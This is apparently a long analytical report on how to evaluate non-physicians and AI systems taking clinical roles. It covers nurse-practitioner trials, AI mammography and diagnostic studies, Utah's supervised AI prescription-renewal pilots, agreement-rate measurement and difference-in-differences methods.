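The choice of margin can determine a trial's conclusion, as it did in a South African trial by Sanne and colleagues (2010). The trial compared nurses with doctors in managing patients taking HIV drugs, using an outcome that combined several kinds of treatment failure. This outcome occurred in 48% of the nurses' patients and 44% of the doctors', a hazard ratio of 1.09 with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.33. The researchers concluded that nurses were non-inferior. They could not have concluded this with a margin of 1.25, because the confidence interval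 extended beyond it.

In these trials, poor conduct can also have the unusual effect of making a worse practitioner look acceptable. When patients switch between groups or see both kinds of practitioner, the two groups' results tend to converge, and similar results count in the newcomer's favor.

### Nurse practitioners and primary care doctors

Mundinger, Kane and Lenz published the best-known trial of nurse practitioners in *JAMA* in 2000. They randomly assigned 1,316 patients to nurse practitioners or primary care doctors. Most of the patients had come through an emergency department or urgent care centre in New York. The nurse practitioners had the same authority, responsibilities and productivity requirements as the doctors, so the trial tested independent practice rather than delegated work.

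After six months the researchers found no significant differences between the nurse practitioners' patients and the doctors' patients in overall health or in test results for diabetes and asthma. Among patients with high blood pressure, those who saw nurse practitioners had a slightly lower diastolic reading (82 against 85 mmHg). The two groups were equally satisfied after the first appointment. At six months the doctors' patients gave higher ratings on one of four measures (4.2 against 4.1 out of 5). The groups' use of health services did not differ significantly over the year.

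The American Medical Association objected to the "narrow population", which California Healthline's *JAMA* summary describes as mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women enrolled in Medicaid. Harold Sox, an internist who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the evidence that the two professions are interchangeable "far from convincing", according to FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000). He also noted that the trial had not tested complex or emergency cases. Six months is a short time to judge the care of diabetes or high blood pressure, which do most of their damage over years.

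Some of the researchers answered the last point by following patients for longer. In 2004 they reported no significant differences in health or satisfaction after two years, but they had data on only 406 patients, less than a third of the original group, so this answer is only partly convincing. Longer follow-up does less to answer the objection about case mix. A regulator could address that objection by limiting the newcomer's practice to the kinds of patient in the trial.

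The trial also had few practitioners. *Systematic review of whether nurse practitioners working in primary care can provide equivalent care to doctors* (Horrocks and colleagues, 2002) lists seven nurse practitioners, all in one practice, who looked after 806 patients, and 17 doctors who looked after 510. The number of patients is respectable, but seven nurse practitioners is a tiny sample, and the result could have come from those seven being unusually good.

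Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues (2018) combined 18 randomised trials and graded how certain they were of each finding. Their review, *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care*, was written for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.

| Outcome | Nurses compared with doctors (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Relative risk 0.77 (0.57 to 1.03) | Low |
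| Systolic blood pressure | 3.7 mmHg lower (1.4 to 6.0) | Moderate |
| Patient satisfaction | Very slightly higher | Moderate |
| Number of prescriptions | Relative rate 0.99 (0.95 to 1.03) | High |
| Emergency department visits | Relative rate 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09) | High |
| Length of consultation | 39% longer (30% to 52%) | Moderate |
| Cost of care | Too varied to combine | Very low |

Taken at face value, the result for deaths rules out an increase of more than about 3%, which would satisfy a very strict margin. But the trials behind it covered work as different as telephone advice and HIV treatment, and leaving out one trial moved the estimate from 0.77 to 0.56. The findings on prescriptions and emergency visits are much firmer but matter less to patients.

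Laurant and colleagues judged the trial by Mundinger and colleagues to be at high risk of bias because fewer than 80% of patients completed follow-up and patients may have crossed between groups. Excluding it did not change the combined results much, so the case for nurses no longer depends on the trial that people argued about most.

The nurses in these trials often had help. In four trials they had protocols or computerised decision tools that the doctors lacked, and in many they could ask a doctor for advice. In a Spanish trial, nurses referred the patient to a doctor in 14% of consultations. The trials therefore tested nurses with this support. A trial of an AI agent with a clinician on call would similarly test the two together, so a good result would not justify removing the clinician.

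Oona Hayes, a Canadian family physician, objected to Cochrane that the review had generalised from patients with particular diseases, mixed nurses with very different training, and relied on some trials that were 45 years old. The reviewers agreed to drop two trials in rheumatology and conceded that they could not tell how a nurse's level of education affected the results. They replied that most of the trials dated from 2010 or later, but by their own list only seven of the 18 did, and two of those were the rheumatology trials. Hayes's point about age seems right, although it is not obvious in which direction the older trials would bias the results, since the training of both professions has changed since the 1970s.

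### Breast screening with one reader or two

The largest randomised trial of AI in a clinical role comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, about half to this arrangement and half to standard double reading.

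*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises a later analysis, in which the rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it, a 29% increase in detection with 44% less reading work.

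Screening picks up some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round. A system that missed dangerous tumours would raise this rate.

The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), found that AI support was non-inferior. ReachMD reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, which implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio between them. The upper limit is within a non-inferiority margin of 20% but would exceed a margin of 15%.

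ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". This overstates the result. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%, and the expert panel behind the European position paper notes that the reduction was not significant. The better evidence of improvement is in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives this as 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups.

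At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial is strong evidence for replacing the second reader on lower-scoring examinations but only indirect evidence for letting AI clear any examination alone. That would need its own trial, in which AI alone reads one group's mammograms.

### The first autonomous diagnostic system

An AI system called IDx-DR did reach that level of autonomy in 2018, in a narrower task. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the system decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, without a clinician interpreting the images.

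Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes who had no history of retinopathy. The system's maker, Digital Diagnostics, reports in *Pivotal trial results behind the FDA's first ever clearance* that the system identified 87% of patients with retinopathy and correctly cleared 90% of those without it, and that 96% of patients had usable images. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in April 2018.

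Abràmoff and colleagues compared the system's results with the judgement of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, not with that of people who do the job. The trial therefore shows how often the system was right, but not whether a local eye doctor would have been right more often. Most working practitioners would probably not meet the reading centre's standard. The trial also could not show whether the system saved anyone's sight.

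A later trial compared AI with something closer to the care patients really get. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination during their clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. If those figures applied to adults, a system that catches 87% of cases would find far more disease than specialists who caught every case but whom most patients never visited. The best comparison for a newcomer may sometimes be with no care at all, although a profession defending its role will prefer to be compared at its best.

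### An AI and clinicians under the same limits

Conversational systems are harder to test than image readers because they influence the information they receive. One such system, Google's AMIE, interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compared a restricted version, guardrailed AMIE, with a group of 20 early-career primary care physicians and a second group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants.

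Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one for the AI and for both clinician groups. The AI or clinician taking the history had to avoid giving individual medical advice, and then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A more experienced physician, who did not know who had written the drafts, edited them and decided whether to send the message. Independent physicians then graded the work.

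| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Overall quality rated favourably after oversight | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The supervising physicians' edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93% of the AI's cases, and made it worse in 22%. Overseeing a case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

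The clinicians worked under the same rules as the AI, but those rules put them at a disadvantage. Physicians ordinarily discuss possible diagnoses as they go, and here they had to avoid doing so while working by text, without training. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in real practice. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants beat physicians at diagnosis, which supports that warning because it suggests the exercise may have rewarded thorough form-filling more than medical judgement. The AI's notes were also much longer than the clinicians', so graders may have guessed which were which.

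In the trial by Mundinger and colleagues, the newcomers had to do the doctors' job as the doctors already did it, whereas in the AMIE study the doctors had to do a job designed for the AI. Google funded the AMIE study and employed its authors, and a company proposing such a role for its own system has good reason to study that role. But a regulator would want to see the AI compared with clinicians working in their usual way.

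### Real patients in a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) have since tested a version of AMIE with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports on 100 adults who had booked urgent care appointments at a large academic practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history and offered possible diagnoses to discuss, and the clinic's staff received the transcript and a summary.

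A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in serious distress or AMIE's advice might cause harm. No physician stopped a conversation. After each one, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors, so the lack of stops shows only that the physicians saw no mistake bad enough to interrupt, not that AMIE made none.

Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's records. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75%. Evaluators compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's practitioners, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but judged the practitioners' plans more practical and cost-effective.

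Unlike the other trials, this study was designed to test feasibility and had no comparison group, because every patient used AMIE. It found "no significant difference", but with only 100 patients there could still be a considerable one. The practitioners also received AMIE's list of diagnoses before they saw each patient, which may have influenced both their own diagnoses and the records later used to determine the right answer. However, the practitioners had the advantage of being able to examine patients, which AMIE could not do. A randomised trial in which half the patients skipped the AI conversation would remove much of this uncertainty.

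### Applying a trial's result elsewhere

Trials are a good way to measure average performance on common outcomes among the patients and practitioners who took part. Nurses vary, so a trial with seven of them provides only a little evidence about the next thousand, and Laurant and colleagues recommend that future trials recruit more practitioners rather than more patients. But copies of one AI model are identical, so a trial of one is effectively a trial of all. The result may still not carry over to the next version.

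MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). In MASAI the top score brings in a second radiologist, so installing the update, though it looks like an improvement, would change which mammograms get a second reader. MASAI's final results came out more than four years after the first women enrolled, and most developers release several versions in that time.

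Rerunning stored cases is a sensible check on an update and takes far less time than a new trial. Evaluators should compare the results with those of the original human practitioners as well as those of the previous version. If each version is allowed to be two percentage points worse than the last, the fifth update could be ten points worse than the original even though every update passed.

Trials mostly cannot detect rare harms. A trial of more than 100,000 women found only 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. For a harm ten times rarer, the counts would have been about eight and nine. Trials also cannot detect a decline in performance that begins after they end, as patients change or staff grow used to relying on the system.

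Whether a result applies at another site depends partly on what that site does now and on which patients the study left out. Many American clinics have a single radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reader for AI to replace, and the Swedish comparison doesn't match the choice they face. The Boston study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, anyone whose main language was not English, and anyone who had only a mobile phone to use. A clinic that serves many such patients would learn little about them from the study, even though a shortage of doctors might make it especially keen to use the system.

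## Supervised pilots under a temporary legal waiver

Testing an AI agent in a role the law reserves for humans is illegal without official permission. In a waiver pilot, a regulator gives that permission by suspending only the rule that prohibits the trial, and only for named participants. The regulator also restricts the tasks and patients and requires qualified people to review the work. When the waiver expires, the rule applies again unless the regulator extends the pilot or the legislature changes the law, so nobody has to prove harm to end the pilot.

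Pilots seldom assign patients at random, and some have no comparison group. Their value as evidence therefore depends heavily on what the regulator requires participants to measure. Participants in two older American pilots measured a lot, and the two pilots ended very differently.

### Abortion care in California

California has had a standing programme for such pilots since 1972, now called the Health Workforce Pilot Projects programme. A state health agency can waive scope-of-practice law while a hospital, clinic, non-profit college or public body trains people for a new role and then employs them in it.

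In 2007, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco began Project 171, which trained nurse practitioners, certified nurse midwives and physician assistants to perform aspiration abortions in the first three months of pregnancy. State law reserved the procedure for physicians. The project let trainees perform it once their trainers judged them competent.

*Safety of Aspiration Abortion Performed by Nurse Practitioners, Certified Nurse Midwives, and Physician Assistants Under a California Legal Waiver* (Weitz, Taylor and colleagues, 2013) compared 5,675 procedures by newly trained non-physician clinicians with 5,812 by physicians in the same organisations. The study counted every complication up to four weeks after the procedure and used a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points, set in advance.

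Complications followed 1.8% of the newcomers' procedures and 0.9% of the physicians', a difference of 0.87 points (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.29). The newcomers passed because the whole interval was below the 2-point margin, but they would have failed with a margin of 1 point. The interval also excludes zero, so their complication rate was probably higher than the physicians'. A 2-point margin was generous for a procedure with a complication rate of 0.9%, since it would have allowed that rate to triple.

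The case for admitting them was still good. Only six of the 152 complications in the study were major, and the physicians had much more experience with the procedure. Patients were not randomly assigned, but comparing similar patients in the two groups gave almost the same difference (0.83 points).

A bill to change the law failed in 2012, and the legislature extended the waiver instead. In October 2013, after the results came out, California passed a law that let all three professions perform the procedure from January 2014. For the first two years, it required nurse practitioners and midwives to train under the project's own protocols. That requirement was a sensible use of the pilot's results, because the evidence covered only people with that training.

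### Psychologists who prescribed for the US military

In 1991 the US Defense Department began training psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs, a task it had left to physicians and a few other professions. The department decides what its clinicians may do in military hospitals, so it needed no state waiver, but the project was otherwise designed like a pilot under a waiver. The psychologists took medical courses and spent a year treating patients under supervision. Graduates were then to treat adults aged 18 to 65 who had no serious physical illness. Ten people graduated before the project ended in 1997.

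The department hired the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, a society of researchers who study psychiatric drugs, to evaluate the project. Its panel visited the graduates at work and interviewed their supervisors and colleagues. The panel's final report, in 1998, found that all ten graduates had performed very well and that their prescribing had harmed no patients. It also found near-unanimous agreement that they knew less medicine than psychiatrists. People who had worked with them put their medical knowledge at about the level of a third- or fourth-year medical student. Many of those interviewed, including some graduates, doubted that psychologists could safely prescribe outside the military, where they would not have a team of physicians close by.

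The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in *Need for More Prescribing Psychologists Is Not Adequately Justified* (1997) that the Defense Department already had more psychiatrists than its wartime plans required. It put the project's cost at about $6.1 million, or $610,000 per graduate. In *Prescribing Psychologists* (1999), it reported that the graduates were doing well but had little effect on the military's readiness or costs.

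The newcomers did the job well and the project still closed, because the panel assessed their competence while the auditors assessed whether they were needed. The cost per graduate would probably have fallen in a larger programme, since much of it went on setting up the training. With software, once one copy of an agent is ready, another costs little. A pilot of AI agents is therefore less likely to fail on cost, so the decision depends more on the evidence of safety.

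Ten people is also a small sample. Their clean record is encouraging, but the project selected and supervised them with unusual care, so it provided little evidence of how hundreds of graduates would perform in private practice. New Mexico nonetheless authorized psychologists to prescribe in 2002.

### How the Doctronic pilot works

Utah's programme covers AI in any regulated industry, and the participants are usually companies with a product to sell. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can grant a waiver only if the agency that regulates the industry also signs. In medicine, that agency is the state's licensing division.

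The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic sets out each step of a prescription renewal. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. Doctronic then checks a national prescription database and sends the case to a physician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. Next, the AI asks the patient about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal.

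The system must pass a case to a physician when it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

The drug list has about 190 entries, ranging from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants, non-insulin diabetes drugs and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, describes the list as excluding controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office has since removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

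Physicians do less checking in each successive phase.

| Phase | Cases covered | What physicians check | Measures added in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
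| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and all escalated cases as a group each quarter | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

Published accounts of these phases conflict. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the condition for leaving phase one as 250 renewals in each class of drug, while the signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. Both were right at some point, because the office later changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions. The drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list leaves phase one.

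The disagreement about phase two matters more. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase and allows sampling only in phase three. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's list of changes to the agreement includes the first gate and the two drugs but not phase two, so full review still appears to be required. A 10% sample would cover only about 100 of the 1,000 cases.

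The agreement also names agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no figure for it. Moving to phase two requires a set number of cases and the office's approval, which depends on an official's judgement. This leaves room for common sense, but outsiders cannot tell in advance what result would hold the system back. The office describes its clinical pilots as advancing "on evidence, not on schedule", which is hard to verify when the only published figure is the number of cases required.

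Before the pilot began, the main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, which Doctronic included in its proposal. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two chief executives were among the study's authors. The study tested diagnosis of new complaints, while the pilot involved renewing long-term medicines.

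### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

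The AI escalated the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought it was right to do so in 69% of clinical escalations and judged the remaining 31% overly cautious. If these percentages apply to all requests, then out of every 100:

- 66 were renewals that the first physician approved;
- 4 were renewals that only the second physician approved;
- 2 were renewals that neither approved;
- 19 were escalations that physicians thought necessary;
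- 9 were escalations that they thought unnecessary.

The two renewals in a hundred that neither physician approved are the most worrying, because in phase two they would have gone straight to a pharmacy. Some of them may have been harmless. In an earlier update, about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated the risk in every disagreement as minor-to-moderate at most. The office also reported that outside testers had found potential weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system, but it thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

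Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given the unnecessary escalations. This would help patients who now wait for a physician they don't need. But the AI escalated both the nine unnecessary cases and the 19 necessary ones, so it presumably can't distinguish them well. Making it less cautious will probably cause it to renew some prescriptions it should have escalated, so it would make sense to restart the count of 250 after any substantial tuning.

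The pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it. Its original 12-month term ran until October 2026, and the office says any continuation would be a new decision. Having physicians approve every renewal for that long is slow, but it has produced the only published data on how the system performs with real patients.

### Legion Health and the pilots that followed

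Utah's second prescribing pilot has a narrower scope and much stricter conditions than the first. The AI system at Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, may renew maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants for stable patients, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. It must pass the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

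According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions, which they review before anything goes to the pharmacy. They must then agree with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. After that, physicians check a random sample each month. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have fallen short of the 98% threshold.

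By October 2026 Utah had approved three more pilots. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, Vaidya (2026) says they could lead to treatment without human review. In two of them, August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. Neither had started by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

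The third, Nolla Health, goes further than the others because its system writes first prescriptions. It diagnoses mild and moderate acne in adults from photographs and a set of questions, then chooses from a list of creams and gels that physicians approved in advance. It cannot prescribe pills and must turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ too. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a first stage of 100 patients in which a physician approves each prescription. For the next 500 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after they are sent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a first stage in which two independent physicians approve every prescription. To pass this stage, a system must reach 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment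 by the AI. The second version is a much better test because having two physicians judge each case separately also shows how often physicians disagree, and the hard-stop rule counts dangerous mistakes separately from differences of opinion.

Nolla has reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases before the pilot, so the company already expected to pass a 95% gate. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a regulator would not want to admit a system that was likely to fail, but it means the gate checks that nothing has gone wrong and does not establish what the standard should be.

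The newer pilots also require a return to closer supervision when something goes wrong. Companies must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every case. California's and the military's pilots could send an individual trainee who performed poorly for more supervision, but copies of an AI all share the same fault, so the rule has to cover every copy at once.

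### What an agreement rate measures

All of Utah's prescribing pilots rely on the agreement rate, the share of an agent's decisions that a human reviewer would also have made. It is a reasonable first measure because it is easy to collect and available within days, whereas harm from a bad renewal might take months to appear. But it has several weaknesses, some of which appear in Doctronic's own figures.

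Physicians disagree with one another. In Doctronic's data, the first reviewer approved 91% of the recommended renewals, and the second, who saw only the cases that the first had questioned, approved another 6%. The second reviewer would presumably have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved if they had seen them. If the two reviewers are interchangeable, those would make up another 6% of the total. Both would then have approved 85% of the renewals, exactly one would have approved 12%, and neither would have approved the remaining 3%.

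| How to count agreement | Rate |
|---|---|
| At least one of two reviewers approves | 97% |
| The first reviewer approves | 91% |
| Both reviewers approve (estimate) | 85% |

Choosing between these is a policy decision. Counting a renewal as correct if either reviewer approves it settles every disagreement between reviewers in the AI's favor. On the same estimate, two reviewers would agree with each other in about 88% of cases, slightly less often than one of them agrees with the AI. This is consistent with the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, which says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

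That comparison overstates the AI's performance because it covers only cases where the AI had recommended renewal. A system that always answered "renew" would have had the same score on them. Over all requests, the first reviewers seem to have wanted to renew about 74%, counting the unnecessary escalations as cases they would have renewed, so a system that approved everyone would have agreed with them about 74% of the time. Doctronic agreed with them about 85% of the time, which is better, but by less than the 91% suggests.

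Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is about 0.61, because most decisions by both the AI and the physicians are "renew". Kappa is (0.85 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.6, which is conventionally considered fairly good agreement. This is a rough estimate from rounded percentages, and the state could publish a much better one from the individual cases.

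Disagreement between physicians also makes very high gates hard to interpret. If Legion's reviewers differed from one another in 12% of cases, no system could agree with them more than 98% of the time unless they deferred to it. Legion's cases are simpler, so its reviewers may well be more consistent. But unless the state knows how consistent they are, it can't tell whether a score of 98% reflects a good system or reviewers who tend to accept whatever the system recommends.

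Fierce Healthcare notes that Doctronic's published results come from reviews by the company's own physicians. This matters even if the reviewers are honest, because they see the AI's recommendation before they decide, and every case they question takes up their employer's time and leaves it further from passing the gate. The simplest remedy is to have outside physicians judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. Sending a share of the approved cases to a second reviewer, as well as the questioned ones, would replace the 85% estimate with a measurement.

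Reviewers judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered, so the record might look sound even if the AI had failed to ask about a new medicine or had accepted a vague answer. The agreement also asks reviewers to assess the quality of the history. They can notice a missing question in a transcript, but they cannot learn what the patient would have answered. To find out, a clinician would have to telephone some of the patients and take the history again.

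Companies can also raise their agreement rate by escalating more cases. A system that renewed only the easiest tenth of requests could pass almost any gate, but it would be safe without being very useful. Agreement rates therefore mean little unless the share of cases escalated is reported with them, as it was in Doctronic's results.

Above all, agreement with a physician does not show that a renewal is safe for the patient. An AI and a physician may both renew a drug that is damaging the patient's kidneys, because neither has seen a recent blood test. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of from a renewal, but a patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner will go to a hospital and may never tell Doctronic. In California, by contrast, researchers followed patients for four weeks, counted complications, and did the same for the physicians' patients. Utah has no comparison group, so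 its pilot cannot yet show whether Doctronic's patients do better or worse than people who renew through a clinic or people who stop taking their medicine because renewal is too much trouble.

The office accepts part of this. In its three-month update, it acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Putting safety first is reasonable, but the office should start measuring outcomes before it relaxes supervision. Phase one is the safest time to start following patients because a physician still catches mistakes.

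### Critics and the state's replies

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, published a critique of the Doctronic pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises it. Mello credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, but objects that it launched with little evidence of performance and no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. She also points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up, and that automatic renewal could remove this opportunity.

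The state has largely done what the critique asked on publication and evaluation. It released the five-month results in May and has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the October expansion also brought in outside evaluators. For the newer pilots, auditing firms and academic health organisations are to examine decision logs and test the safeguards themselves. The state's slides also list Mello as a member of its advisory group on healthcare AI. However, these changes came after the launch, and they do not make up for the thin evidence on which the state first allowed the system to be used with patients.

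Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April. The state declined in the Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were already receiving the standard of care. This is a good reason to continue phase one, but not to move to phase two, when a physician will no longer approve each renewal beforehand.

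Other critics objected that Doctronic decides on renewals without a patient's full medical record. The prescription database lists which drugs the patient has collected, but not test results, blood pressure readings or a hospital's advice to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its May memorandum that ordinary renewals often involve no more information than this. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

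The memorandum acknowledges that this defence has limits, because an emergency doctor without the record can at least examine the patient, and records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. The office nevertheless decided not to require records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. It recommended that Doctronic offer each patient a choice between sharing their records and having a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse both.

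The office argued in part, not very convincingly, that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. The memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both are on the list. So is levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally set by blood test. The office then proposed that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file and see a physician after about 90 days, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. These sensible conditions in effect require part of the record for the riskier drugs. A similar rule for metformin and levothyroxine would be easy to add.

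Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois who has also criticised the Utah pilots, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before use. Federal law may also limit who can prescribe. The state correctly says that its agreements cover only state law and don't affect the FDA's authority, but this doesn't settle whether the system needs FDA review or whether federal law allows it to prescribe.

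According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's prescription renewal programme. The FDA required the maker of IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, to complete a trial with 900 patients before the system could make decisions without supervision. Doctronic can begin unsupervised renewals in one group of medicines after 250 renewals and a state official's approval.

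## What happened where laws widened a profession's scope

When a legislature widens a profession's scope of practice, thousands of practitioners may start doing the work with ordinary patients, without the close attention of a trial or pilot. Law changes can therefore provide evidence on a larger scale than any pilot can. But nobody chooses the states at random or assigns their patients, so researchers have to separate the law's effect from other influences.

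### Comparing changes

Suppose a state lets nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision, and avoidable emergency visits fall from 50 to 44 per 1,000 residents. New clinics or a mild winter might have caused the drop, so researchers look at how visits changed over the same period in a state that kept its old rule.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that changed its law | 50 | 44 | −6 |
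| State that kept its law | 60 | 57 | −3 |

The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes, a reduction of 3 visits per 1,000. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that visits in both states would have followed the same trend without the new law. It doesn't matter that the second state had more visits to begin with. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers check whether visits in the two states followed similar trends in earlier years.

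When states change their laws at different times, a simple analysis may compare a state that changed later with one that changed earlier and is still adjusting. Newer studies avoid this problem by choosing comparison states that have not recently changed their laws.

The method's main weakness in this field is that practitioners with different scopes may see different patients. Those with a narrower scope usually see easier cases, and widening their scope can change which patients they see. Counting outcomes for all residents of a state avoids most of this problem, but the result then combines the quality of these practitioners' work with the effect of more people getting care. It can show whether residents are better off, but not whether a nurse practitioner is as good as a physician.

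### Nurse practitioners in primary care

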